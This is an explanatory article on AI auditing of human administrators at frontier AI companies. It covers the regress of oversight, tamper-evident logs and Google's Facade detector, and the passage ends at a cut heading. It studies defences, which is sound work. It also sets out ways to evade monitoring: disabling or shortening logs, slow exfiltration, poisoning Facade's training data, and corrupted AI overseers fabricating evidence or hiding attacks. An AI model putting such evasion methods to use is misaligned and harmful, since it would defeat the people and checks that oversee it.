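# AI auditing of human administrators, and who controls the auditor

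## Administrators, access logs and the problem of who checks the checker

AI auditing of human administrators is a proposal from computer security in which an AI model would read the records of what an organisation's administrators do and flag anything suspicious. An administrator is an employee whose account can change systems, permissions or records that other staff cannot change. An audit log records who did what on a computer system, and when. Big organisations produce far more log entries than people can read, and the employees best placed to abuse a system are often the ones who look after its logs. A model could help with the volume. It is less clear that it would help with abuse by the people who manage the logs, because the model would also need an administrator.

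### What an administrator can do

The proposal matters most at companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that these companies use their strongest systems internally first, and that some may never be released. Some staff have privileged access to these systems, and the internal versions may have fewer safeguards than the public ones. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues could point to no public evidence either way on whether companies run internal models with incomplete guardrails.

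An ordinary researcher at such a company can use certain models, read certain code and start experiments within a budget. An administrator can change which models and code are open to a colleague, or to a second account of their own. Administrators may also be able to copy model weights, the large files of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model outside the company's control. Some administrators can use a model without its safeguards, the training and filters that make the public version refuse to help with, for example, a cyberattack. Some can also edit the audit log or switch logging off for an hour.

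Companies also have ways to bypass their usual approvals in an emergency. Break-glass access is an account or procedure that immediately gives someone very wide powers so that they can repair a failed system. Opening the account usually sets off an alert, and somebody reviews the session afterwards. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on the log and the person who reads it.

Administrators' powers are hard to take away. An access control is a rule that determines which accounts can open a file. Somebody has to be able to change the rule when people join, leave or move jobs, and whoever can change it can do so in their own favour. Many companies require a second person to approve sensitive changes. This helps, because a thief then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, but somebody still has to administer the approval software's settings.

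### The regress of oversight

An engineer works with the weights of an unreleased model. A security administrator grants the engineer's access and watches for large downloads, and a security auditor reads the log of what the administrator does. An executive hires the auditor, sets the auditor's budget and decides what happens to the auditor's findings. If the executive wants a private copy of the weights, the executive can tell the administrator to make one and tell the auditor that the matter is closed. Nobody in the chain is above the executive to object. A board of directors could object, but it knows mostly what the executive tells it, and it would need an overseer too. This is the regress of oversight, in which every overseer seems to need another.

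The conventional answer is internal audit, a department that examines whether an organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how an AI developer could set up such a department to check access controls, logging and the protection of model weights, among other things. They acknowledge that outsiders may regard a wholly internal team as "marking one's own homework", and that auditors who come from the technical staff may have to review controls they recently helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company then has to share its most sensitive material with that firm. An administrator can also copy a file in an afternoon, while across industries even high-risk areas are typically audited once a year.

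The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on the design of institutions, discussed this regress in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007). He began with the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked husbands for posting guards over their wives when nobody could trust the guards, and observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Hurwicz modelled an institution as a game in which players can choose illegal moves as well as legal ones, and enforcement succeeds when the consequences make the illegal moves less attractive. He described several ways to achieve this with a finite number of guards. A physical device can enforce a rule without a guard, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some guardians, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", are honest by conviction and have the power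 to discipline those below them. Voters can throw out a supervisor who tolerates corruption. Three guards can form a circle, in which the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Ambition may also be enough, as when senior judicial officials advanced their careers by running a sting against a bribe-taking agency. Hurwicz claimed only that the regress can stop under some conditions. The circle, for instance, works only if being watched makes a guard behave honestly.

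Several of these remedies fit an AI company badly. Staff do not elect the head of security, and a circle of three colleagues who check one another fails if all three collude. Honest people with real power are worth having, but a company cannot be sure in advance that it has hired them. An AI auditor is in effect an attempt to build such an intervenor.

### The case for an AI auditor

Suppose a company's systems record ten million events a day and a person needs ten seconds to judge one. Reading them all would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour days, and those people would themselves be a security risk. So human reviewers read only samples, or events that a few fixed rules pick out. A model can read every event, at a small cost for each. A company can also test copies of the model on thousands of staged thefts before relying on it, and again after every change, which nobody can do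 with a human auditor. Nobody can bribe the model, and it has no career for an executive to threaten. Google's Facade, a machine-learning system that looks for unusual activity by the company's own staff, already does a narrower version of this job.

*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (Shlegeris, 2024) is the best-known version of the argument. Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when people cannot fully trust them, and the essay grew out of asking whether the same techniques would work on human staff. It argues that companies already know of policies that would make them more secure, but do not adopt them because the policies need too much labour or raise the question of who would monitor the monitors. Cheap and capable AI labour might remove both obstacles.

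In the essay's main example, a model reads each command an employee types, along with what the employee has been doing, before the computer runs it. If the command looks very suspicious, the model blocks it and alerts somebody else at the company. If it looks only somewhat suspicious, the command runs and the model quietly marks it for later review. This resembles the two-person rule, except that it covers every command, not just a few sensitive ones. Shlegeris also proposed using models to investigate alarms from existing tools that nobody has time to look into, and to write very detailed permission rules that let each employee do their own job and nothing else. Another proposal goes beyond auditing: if a task requires dangerous powers, a model could do it on request and the employee could lose those powers. This would make it harder for employees to hide a trick, because they could only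 describe what they need in English instead of writing the commands themselves.

A clever insider might find words that fool the model. Shlegeris accepted this, but replied that the insider would get few chances to practise, since a spy caught on the first attempt would be dismissed. For some kinds of review, the company could also withhold any text the suspect wrote, so that the suspect couldn't use it to fool the model. Shlegeris was very unsure whether these measures would radically reduce the total risk, but thought it should be possible to drastically cut the risk of insiders stealing large amounts of data.

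The reply about practice is good against most employees but much weaker against those who run the auditor. They can copy the model, try a hundred phrasings on it in private, and use the one that works, and the live system's logs won't show the failed attempts. An honest company can use the same kind of repeated trials to test its auditor thoroughly.

### The objection that the auditor becomes the weak point

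One reader replied to the essay that every security mechanism an organisation adds is also a new target for attack. The more power a company gives its AI overseers, the more useful they become to someone who wants to hide an attack or obstruct an investigation. The commenter gave the example of a company that adds text-message codes to make accounts safer. A thief who takes over a victim's phone number can then use the codes to reset the password and lock the victim out. Similarly, corrupted AI overseers could delete messages about an attack on grounds of confidentiality, fabricate evidence, and report the one employee who notices as a leaker. The commenter argued that insiders are the most likely to manage this because they know best which attacks work.

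The commenter replied that a company using AI to build a better model can test whether the model is better. A security system built with AI is harder to test, because it may satisfy its builders and still have a hole, and an attacker needs only one way in. Early operating systems and encryption schemes were insecure, and the commenter saw no reason to expect the first AI security systems to do better.

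Shlegeris's essay covers only models that nobody has reason to think are plotting against their owners, but the commenter's objection still holds, because an honest model can end up in a dishonest person's hands. The objection is stronger when the auditor can do more. Someone who takes control of a model that can block commands, delete messages and lock accounts could do serious damage with it. A model that can only read logs and send alerts is less dangerous, but it can still raise a false alarm about an innocent employee or give a false clean report that people believe. The false clean report does more harm if the company has cut back its other checks because it has an AI auditor. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point about continuous auditing by software, counting oversight of the automated audit systems among its costs.

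Using an AI model as the auditor therefore does not in itself end the regress of checkers who need checking. Hurwicz's intervenor acts on their own conscience, whereas other people train the auditing model, write its instructions and decide who receives its reports.

### Three adversaries

How much this matters depends on which insiders the company is guarding against. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the danger that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, and argues that the most significant insider threat comes from the top of the company. Senior executives may hold or demand permissions that let them use models without guardrails or build secret loyalties (undisclosed dispositions to serve a particular person or group) into new ones. The report therefore recommends security that is "robust to even the most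 senior insiders". It also recommends that AI projects log their own staff's use of AI and review those logs for signs that somebody tried to get round security or plant a loyalty. It argues that refusals and live filters are not enough, because some misuse looks harmless in any one session and becomes visible only when a reviewer compares the pattern across many sessions with the person's actual duties.

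Forethought would also let staff use models without guardrails only through interfaces that record each use, or only with several people's permission. Better still, a company might avoid training such models at all, but this is difficult because technical staff constantly retrain models for research, and any retraining could remove a safeguard. Forethought concedes that many of its measures would slow work down or create legal risk, and that a powerful leader could remove them. It hopes they will become harder to remove once they are well established and easy to work with. This hope is modest but reasonable, because an executive who needs several people to dismantle a working system has to reveal the plan to them.

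An auditing system may face three different adversaries, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

- A rogue administrator misuses the powers of the job but has no hold over the auditor. This is the person Shlegeris mostly had in mind. Against them the main questions are whether the logs are complete and whether the model is good at spotting theft.
- A rogue controller of the auditor can change the auditing model, its instructions, its settings, its inputs or the route its alerts take. Such a person need not have any technical skill, since an executive who can order the change controls the auditor as surely as the engineer who types it. A rogue controller may steal nothing. They might use the auditor to watch a rival, or to build a case against a critic.
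- The two may act together, or one person may hold both jobs, which is easy to imagine in a small security team. The administrator takes the weights and the controller makes sure that no alert reaches anyone. A more accurate model gives no protection here if the controller can simply discard what it finds.

### From a log entry to a decision

The auditing system itself is a short chain of steps, and different people have a hand in each.

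1. Records go in. Computers across the company write down logins, opened files, commands and changes of permission, and other software carries these entries to a central store where the auditing model can read them. The people who could interfere are the administrators of the machines that write the entries, the staff who run the store, and whoever decides which events the company records at all.
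2. A model scores them. It reads each event together with some context, such as the person's role and recent work, and gives it a number for how suspicious it looks. Those who train or choose the model could interfere, as could those who write its instructions, install its updates or run the computers it runs on. So could the employee under review, who writes some of the text that the model reads.
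3. A threshold selects. Events that score above a set level, the alert threshold, go forward to a human reviewer, unless an exemption (a rule that leaves out a person, a role or a type of event) removes them. Whoever sets the level or grants exemptions could interfere, and so could any manager with the standing to ask for one.
4. People receive alerts. Software sends each alert to a list of reviewers, who read it and look at the underlying records. The person who maintains the list could interfere, as could the reviewers and the managers who assign their work.
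5. Someone acts. A reviewer closes the case or passes it up, and a person with more authority decides whether to suspend an account, question an employee or call in the board. Anyone who can overrule that decision could interfere, including an executive whom the alert concerns.

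## The records the auditing model reads and who can alter them

An auditing model's only evidence of what administrators do is log entries, which pass through several machines before reaching the model. If an administrator of any of those machines alters the log to hide something, there may be nothing suspicious left in it for even a very good model to find.

### One copied file

Suppose an administrator at an AI company logs in to a storage server at 09:00 and copies a file of model weights to a private disk. The server's operating system can record which account read the file, and a small logging program turns that record into a log entry with a time, an account name and a file name. The server's administrator has more ways to interfere with the log than anyone who handles it later. They can stop the logging program before copying the file, so that no entry is created. They can copy the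 file from a backup, which the program may not monitor. They can use a colleague's account, so that the entry names the account correctly but points to the wrong person. They can also write false entries by hand, because someone with full control of the server can produce any entry that the logging program can.

The logging program sends its entries in batches to a collection server. Whoever runs the sending machine can hold a batch back for a few hours, and network staff can block it. The collection server's staff can remove information less noticeably by changing its processing rules. These servers often discard entries that engineers regard as noise and rewrite the rest into a common format, so a new rule that drops all file reads by backup software or shortens long file names looks like routine maintenance.

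The entries then go to a central store, whose administrators can edit them, delete them, or set the store to delete them automatically after a day instead of the usual year. Finally, a program selects entries and passes them to the auditing model with context such as the person's job and any open work orders. The engineer who maintains this program can make it skip entries from a particular server. Anyone who can edit work orders can add one for a "planned migration of weights, 09:00 to 10:00", which makes the theft look like assigned work.

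The usual advice is to keep the people who run a system away from its logs. A rule from the US standards agency NIST, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, limits log management to some privileged users, because those under audit may stop the recording or change the records. Open Security Architecture lists NIST's related measures, which include write-once media and storage on a physically separate system.

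Separation leaves fewer people with power over the logs, but someone still has that power. In *AI Integrity*, a report on how AI companies could prevent secret changes to their models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that insiders already know where the monitoring has gaps, and that senior leaders can pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne want AI developers to keep training data in write-once storage, require several people's approval for changes to it, and keep tamper-proof logs of changes to the programs that filter it.

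### The theft at Ubiquiti

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer and cloud administrator at a maker of wireless equipment, interfered with his employer's records at more than one of these points. The Justice Department's documents refer to the firm only as "Company-1", but Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) names it as Ubiquiti. Sharp had credentials for the company's accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and GitHub, a service that stores code.

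In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023) reports that he hid this by altering log retention policies, which determine how long a system keeps its logs. According to the indictment, he set certain logs to expire after one day. He also renamed session files so that coworkers would appear responsible.

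In January 2021, while working on the team that was repairing the damage, Sharp sent the company a ransom note, pretending to be an anonymous hacker, and asked for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home in March, he posed as a whistleblower and told the press that an unknown intruder had taken over the company's AWS accounts. The share price fell by about 20 per cent. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, and in May a judge sentenced him to six years in prison, rejecting his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill".

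Some of the evidence against Sharp came from sources he could not edit. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021), says that he connected through a virtual private network, a service that hides a user's network address. When his home internet failed briefly during the copying, his home network address became visible. Investigators also had records that he had bought the service the previous July. Sharp replied that somebody else must have used his PayPal account.

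An auditing model might have caught the bulk download while it was happening. A day later, it could have had far fewer records to read, some of them implicating the wrong people, and its alerts might have gone to Sharp's own team. But shortening how long logs are kept has few innocent explanations during a large download, and a model could flag the change if it were recorded somewhere Sharp could not reach.

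### A chain of fingerprints

It is hard to stop an administrator from altering a stored entry, but a company can make the alteration detectable. The basic tool is a hash, or fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data with the same code.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers the entry and the fingerprint before it. If *X*ᵢ is the entry at position *i* and H is the program that computes fingerprints, then

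*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ),

where ‖ means placing one piece of data after the other. The table shows a log of four entries, with invented fingerprints of four characters each. The last column gives the fingerprints that result if the administrator changes entry 2 to "opens a help page".

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrator logs in | a41c | a41c |
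| 2 | Administrator copies the weights file | 7be2 | 19c7 |
| 3 | Administrator removes a disk | d905 | e250 |
| 4 | Administrator logs out | 3f68 | 8b1d |

If the administrator changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who recomputes its fingerprint gets 19c7 but finds 7be2 in the log. If the administrator also replaces 7be2 with 19c7, entry 2 looks correct but entry 3 does not, because its fingerprint, d905, was computed partly from 7be2. Correcting entry 3's fingerprint causes the same mismatch in entry 4, so to hide the change the administrator has to recompute every fingerprint from the altered entry to the end of the log.

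A computer can quickly recompute the fingerprints, even for a long log, so the forged chain is internally consistent. The only remaining sign of forgery is that the chain ends in the fingerprint 8b1d instead of 3f68. If the administrator runs every machine that holds a copy of 3f68, nobody can prove the forgery. Somebody outside the administrators' control therefore has to hold the latest fingerprint.

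### When the administrator controls the machine

A company could avoid much of this trouble by sending each entry immediately to a trusted machine. Links are not always fast or reliable enough for this, so *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method for a machine that reports only occasionally. At the start, the logging machine and the trusted machine share a secret key. The logging machine writes an entry, adds it to a hash chain and seals the result with a code that nobody can compute without the key. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one.

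Hashing works in only one direction, so an attacker who takes over the machine after entry 500 can use the key for entry 501 to work out all later keys, but none of the earlier ones. The attacker therefore can't change entry 300 and reseal it. The trusted machine still has the original key, so it can recompute all the others and check every seal.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the machine controls what it writes from then on. The attacker can also delete old entries, and the trusted machine will discover this only when the two machines next communicate. Cryptography can't prevent deletion. Preventing it requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

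The method protects less against an administrator than against an outside hacker. The logging machine may record the early stages of a break-in before the hacker has full control, but an administrator has control from the beginning. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey warned that logs of this kind work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written." The trusted machine is also a weakness, because it holds the original key, and anyone with that key can forge the entire log. The trusted machine should therefore not belong to the department that the log covers.

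Schneier and Kelsey also proposed that machines exchange their latest fingerprints from time to time and write them into one another's logs. Someone who rewrites one log then has to rewrite the others to match, which is much harder for an administrator with a single server than for one who runs the whole fleet.

### Merkle trees

A checker who holds only the last fingerprint of a million-entry hash chain has to process almost all the later entries to confirm that entry 2 belongs to the chain. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, greatly reduces this work.

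For a log of four entries, the program computes fingerprints A, B, C and D, one for each entry. It joins A and B and fingerprints the pair to get AB, does the same with C and D to get CD, and then fingerprints AB and CD together to get a single top fingerprint. A change to any entry changes every fingerprint above it, including the top one. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the same arrangement.

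A checker who holds the top fingerprint can confirm entry 2 with only the entry itself, A and CD. The checker computes B from the entry, joins it with A to get AB, joins AB with CD, and compares the result with the top fingerprint. A log of four entries needs two extra fingerprints, a log of eight needs three, and each further doubling adds one. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so about 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that one entry is among a million. At 32 bytes each, a common size, they total 640 bytes.

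*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for a situation much like that of a dishonest administrator. It assumes that the machine keeping the log can't be trusted, and that independent checkers regularly require it to prove that it is working correctly. In a log of 80 million events, the prototype could prove that a randomly chosen event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data. A hash chain would have needed 40 million fingerprints on average, or about 800 megabytes.

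Their history tree, a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive, also provides a proof that today's log begins with the whole of yesterday's. Without this proof, a dishonest log-keeper could rewrite the log from an earlier point and present the new version as the only one. Each version would be internally consistent, so a checker would have to compare the two to detect the change.

Labels also help when a program selects entries for the auditing model. The machine that creates an entry can label it, for example as concerning model weights, and the tree carries the label upwards. If the model's software requests every entry with that label, the store has to return them with a proof that the branches it left out contain no others, so a storage administrator can't quietly omit one. This depends on the label being right, and the administrator of the machine that created the entry may be the person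 who applies it.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. A company that records ten million events a day averages about 116 a second, and Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 a second on a single processor core.

### Who keeps the latest fingerprint

All of this depends on an honest person or organisation keeping the top fingerprint and checking the log against it. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible checker. If the log-keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular fingerprint, it can alter the entries beneath that fingerprint without being caught. The log-keeper might also show one history to the auditing model and another to an outside checker, so checkers have to compare the fingerprints they receive, or the log-keeper can publish each one where everybody sees the same version, such as in a newspaper.

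AWS's CloudTrail service records activity in a customer's cloud account and can keep a hash chain of those records. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service produces an hourly digest file, which contains a fingerprint of each log file from that hour and the signature of the previous digest. CloudTrail signs every digest with its own private key, so a customer's administrator can't rebuild the chain and sign it again. The administrator may still be able to delete the digests, because they arrive in the same storage area as the logs. Switching on the feature only creates the digests, and somebody still has to run the check.

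An administrator can also switch the feature off and on again. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that the new chain then starts with a digest whose fields for the previous digest are empty, and that no digest covers the logs from while the feature was off. Anyone who checks will see the break. But AWS also warns that delivery faults can make a chain look broken temporarily, which gives the administrator a plausible excuse.

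A frontier AI company could send its top fingerprint every few minutes to an outside audit firm, a regulator and a member of its board, and could publish a fingerprint of the auditing model in the same way. Unlike an ordinary outside audit, this exposes no sensitive material, because a fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the entries it covers. Each holder only has to store a short code and produce it on request, and an insider who wants to alter old entries has to corrupt every holder. This shortens the chain of overseers who must themselves be overseen, but only for changes made after the fingerprint has been sent. If the company sends one an hour, an administrator has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries.

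### Events that nobody recorded

Fingerprints protect a record only once it is in the log. They can't show that the record was true or reveal an event that was never recorded. An administrator who turns off logging, copies the weights, and turns logging back on can leave a log in which every fingerprint is correct.

Records are often incomplete even when nobody has turned off logging. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail by default records changes to a storage area's settings, including the rules on how long files stay there, but not requests for individual files. Under those settings, the log would show a retention change much like Sharp's but not the copying of a weights file. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security advice, recommends recording file-level activity wherever a customer keeps sensitive data, but AWS charges extra for this, so an insider may be able to keep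 it off just by objecting to the cost.

The best remedy is probably a second record from a source the same administrator doesn't run. Copying a terabyte of weights affects the storage server, the network's traffic counters and the machine that receives the file, and a door system may show who was in the building. An auditing model is well suited to comparing such records line by line. If the traffic counters show a terabyte leaving a server whose own log shows no large transfer, the model can flag the mismatch without knowing what the file was.

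Records from separate systems don't provide an independent check if the same person or team can alter all of them. One small team may administer the server, the network and the door system, or a single master account may open all three. A thief can also copy data slowly enough to stay within the normal variation in traffic, taking a terabyte in 100 days at ten gigabytes a day. Records from different systems also disagree for innocent reasons, such as clocks that are a few minutes apart. If the model raises too many false alarms, somebody will tell it to ignore small differences.

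Another remedy is to have each machine send a regular signal and have the auditing system raise an alert when the signal stops. CloudTrail's digests can serve as this signal, because AWS delivers one even for an hour with no activity. The alert catches an administrator who kills the logging program, but not one who leaves it running and filters out a single type of event.

Logs can also go missing by accident. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* (2024) reports that a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents began disrupting log uploads on 2 September 2024. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company lost some security logs from a period of more than two weeks, including logs from Entra, which manages logins, and Sentinel, which security teams use to look for attacks. Microsoft said a security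 compromise was not the cause. Because some logs still arrived, an alarm that triggers only when logs stop completely could have missed the loss. An insider who caused a similar loss on purpose could plausibly blame a bug.

Counting gaps in the numbering of log entries can reveal some partial losses. The logging program numbers each entry, so if 4,102 and 4,104 arrive without 4,103, the collector can detect that one is missing. This works well against interference in transit or in the log store, but not against the administrator of the original machine, who can prevent an event from receiving a number or restart the count after a reboot. A gap also doesn't show what the missing entry recorded, which might have been a routine status message or the copying of the weights. The company has to decide how many gaps warrant an investigation, and an administrator who knows that number can stay below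 it.

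## How a model picks out suspicious acts by staff, and what it misses

Even with complete and accurate records, an auditing model has to find a handful of harmful acts among millions of ordinary ones. Much of a thief's activity at work, such as opening documents, querying databases and logging in, looks the same as everyone else's. Few companies have published how they tackle this, but Google has described its system, Facade, in some detail. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) report in *Facade* that the system has been the company's "last line of defense" against insiders since 2018, and that in its first weeks it uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected.

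### How Facade scores an access

Facade is a neural network, but not a language model, and it does not read the contents of any document. When an employee opens a file, database table, or internal website or service, Facade computes how well the person and the resource fit together.

Facade describes a resource by the people who have used it. If Ana has opened a chip design file six times, Ben three times and Chloe once, the file's description is 60 per cent Ana, 30 per cent Ben and 10 per cent Chloe. The description changes with every new access, so Facade can handle files created after Google trained the model.

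Facade describes an employee mainly by their colleagues: the people they meet, those whose code they review or who review theirs, those who share their manager, and those in the same cost centre. It gives small meetings more weight than large ones and ignores private meetings. It also includes the employee's type of job and length of service, and updates all of this daily.

One part of the network turns the resource's description into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a direction in space, and another part does the same for the employee. The score is the distance between the two directions. It is low when one of Ana's teammates opens the chip design, and high when a salesperson who has never met anyone on the team opens it.

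Google has very few recorded insider attacks to train on, and the next attack will probably look different. It therefore trains Facade only on ordinary activity, and creates suspicious examples by matching people with resources that someone else opened. If Alice opened a payroll table and Bob opened a chip design, the training program adds two accesses that never happened, in which Alice opens the chip design and Bob opens the payroll table. It labels the real accesses as normal and the invented ones as suspicious, with ten invented accesses for each real one. Some invented accesses are innocent, such as those made by swapping two teammates who do the same job. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, with enough data, labeling these as suspicious does not change the ranking that the network learns.

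That ranking follows a quantity called lift:

lift = *P*(*a*, *c*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*c*))

Here *P*(*a*, *c*) is the share of all accesses in which this kind of resource and this kind of employee occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*c*) are the shares in which each occurs. The lower the lift, the more suspicious the access. Suppose 0.1 per cent of accesses are to merger documents and lawyers make 2 per cent of all accesses. The two would occur together by chance in 0.002 per cent of accesses. If the actual figure is 0.05 per cent, the lift is 25, and a lawyer opening a merger document is normal even though it is rare. If engineers make 40 per cent of all accesses, but only 0.0004 per cent of all accesses are engineers opening merger documents, their lift is 0.01. An unusual job or an obscure file is therefore not enough to make someone look suspicious.

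Facade then drops high-scoring events when several people with similar colleagues open similar resources at about the same time, because they probably have a shared reason. For requests to internal websites and services, this cut the lowest false positive rates more than twentyfold. The filter depends on the assumption that an attacker will find it much harder to control several employees' accounts than one, which may not hold for an administrator who can log in as their colleagues.

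Finally, Facade groups events by person. It takes everything an employee did in the past seven days, sorts it into clusters of similar accesses, and adds up the highest score from each cluster. A thousand requests to one odd website count about as much as one, while five odd accesses of different kinds add up. The designers wanted a total that innocent work could not lower, though they concede that their clustering method does not always guarantee this.

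### Why so few false alarms are tolerable

The false positive rate is the share of innocent events that the auditor flags, and recall is the share of harmful events that it flags. Neither tells a reviewer how likely an alert is to be real. That probability is called precision, and it also depends on how rare harm is:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of events that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. The table applies the formula to a company with 1,000,000 staff actions a day, of which 10 are harmful.

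| Recall | False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | about 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.0003% | 1 | 3 | 25% |

The first auditor finds eight times as many harmful acts, but its reviewers have to read more than 120 false alerts for each true one. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that at 10 million events a day, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alerts a day, and they expect that analysts would soon ignore them. Many of the published systems they compare Facade with have rates of about 1 per cent. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the same problem in security teams generally, where junior analysts usually read the alerts first and become so exhausted by false ones that they struggle to recognise a genuine threat.

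A model with a recall of 10 per cent can still be useful, because one true alert can start an investigation that uncovers the other harmful acts. If an insider commits 30 such acts and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, the chance that all 30 go undetected is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because one person's accesses tend to get similar scores. The argument also fails for a thief who needs only one access. An administrator may already know which server holds the model weights, whereas someone outside the project has to search for what is worth stealing and leaves a trail.

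### Fifteen volunteer insiders

To test Facade, Google asked 15 full-time employees with an interest in security to spend two weeks acting as rogue insiders. Each looked for sensitive information outside their normal area of work, about a media-sharing platform, an unreleased hardware product, security research or AI research. The AI targets included source code and model weights. The volunteers used their own credentials and chose their own methods, but took nothing out of the company. Investigators matched the volunteers' reports to the logs and identified 980 attack events, against a background of about 10 billion events a year. The model had trained on a year of data that ended 90 days before the exercise.

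A reviewer working down Facade's ranking would have reached an attack event after reading less than 0.0003 per cent of all events. Reading the top 1 in 100,000 would have turned up four attack events, all aimed at the hardware product, and reading the top 1 in 10,000 would have exposed attacks on three of the four targets. But at 10 billion events a year, or about 27 million a day, 0.0003 per cent is about 80 events a day, and 1 in 10,000 is about 2,700. Kantchelian and colleagues judged that reviewing single events in this way would take too much work.

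Ranking people worked much better. When reviewers examined the ten highest-ranked people each day, skipping anyone they had examined in the past week, they found 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers. Ten reviews a day is few for a company with more than 100,000 employees, but over two weeks it adds up to 140 reviews, nearly all of innocent people, and 11 or 12 of the attackers would still have gone undetected.

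The test was unusually realistic because the volunteers worked among Google's real activity. But it assumed that an analyst who examines an attacker always recognises the attack, so actual reviewers would probably do somewhat worse. Google also uses other detection systems, so Facade doesn't have to catch everyone alone.

### Teaching the model that theft is normal

Facade learns what is normal from the behaviour of the staff it monitors, so staff can try to poison its training data. For example, someone who plans to steal a file could open it regularly for months so that the next training run includes those accesses as ordinary work.

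Kantchelian and colleagues tested a severe version by copying the volunteers' attack events into the training data and labelling them as normal. Facade still ranked some attack events among the most suspicious 1 in 100,000 with up to four copies of each event, and among the most suspicious 1 in 10,000 with up to 16. With 256 copies, it did worse than a random ranking, rating the attacks as more normal than most genuine work.

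A small amount of targeted poison does far more damage than a large amount of random error. The 256 copies amount to about 250,000 events in a training set of about 10 billion, or roughly 0.003 per cent. Facade could still pick out some attack events when the researchers attributed a random selection of less than 1 per cent of the training events to the wrong people.

Facade keeps only one access per person and resource in each two-hour period, so an ordinary employee would need about 64 eight-hour days to make 256 repetitions by hand. The first visit scores highest and might already raise an alert. An administrator who can write to the training records could insert all the copies in an afternoon. A chain of fingerprints would not expose entries that were already false when they were recorded.

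Employees can also lower a score without waiting for the next training run. Each visit to a file adds the visitor to its history, so later visits look more normal. An employee can also schedule meetings with the target team or review its code to appear connected to it. Kantchelian and colleagues expect this to attract attention, because the team would wonder why a stranger kept inviting them to meetings. This protection is weaker against administrators of the calendar or personnel database, who may be able to add meetings to the record without holding them.

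In another test, a model whose training data ended a year before the attacks did about as well as a newer one at the low false positive rates that matter. A company could therefore train on data from an older period, then check and seal that data rather than update it every month. This would slow poisoning of the training data, although Facade would still use recent histories and colleagues to score each access.

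### The administrator's normal work

Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade's main limitation is that it cannot detect malicious acts that look just like a person's everyday ones. They call Facade unsuitable for catching a rogue employee who opens sensitive files related to their own job, and say Google relies on other defences for this.

For most staff this leaves a fairly narrow gap, but administrators need broad access for their everyday work. A storage administrator, for example, might open files from 40 teams a week to repair permissions and restore backups. The histories of those files already include the administrator and their closest colleagues. If the administrator then opens the weights of an unreleased model, Facade will probably give the access a low score, whether they are moving the file to a new disk or stealing it. The volunteers' attacks don't show how Facade would do here,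 because Google had told them to look outside their normal work.

Other features of Facade's design also limit what it can detect among administrators. It ignores what a person does with a resource, so it can't distinguish checking a file from sharing it. It leaves out the first access to any new resource, because there is no history to compare it with. It also needs a lasting name for each resource to build up that history. Administrators do much of their work by typing commands, and Kantchelian and colleagues describe one-off typed commands as an unsolved problem.

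Facade does not cover service accounts either. These belong to programs, such as the one that makes the nightly backup, and a program has no manager or meetings from which to build a description. An administrator who can run a job under the backup program's account can therefore act without Facade scoring those actions. Similarly, if an AI agent carried out dangerous tasks on employees' behalf, as Shlegeris suggested, Facade could not score its actions unless the company recorded which employee had asked for them.

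### Language models that read the reason

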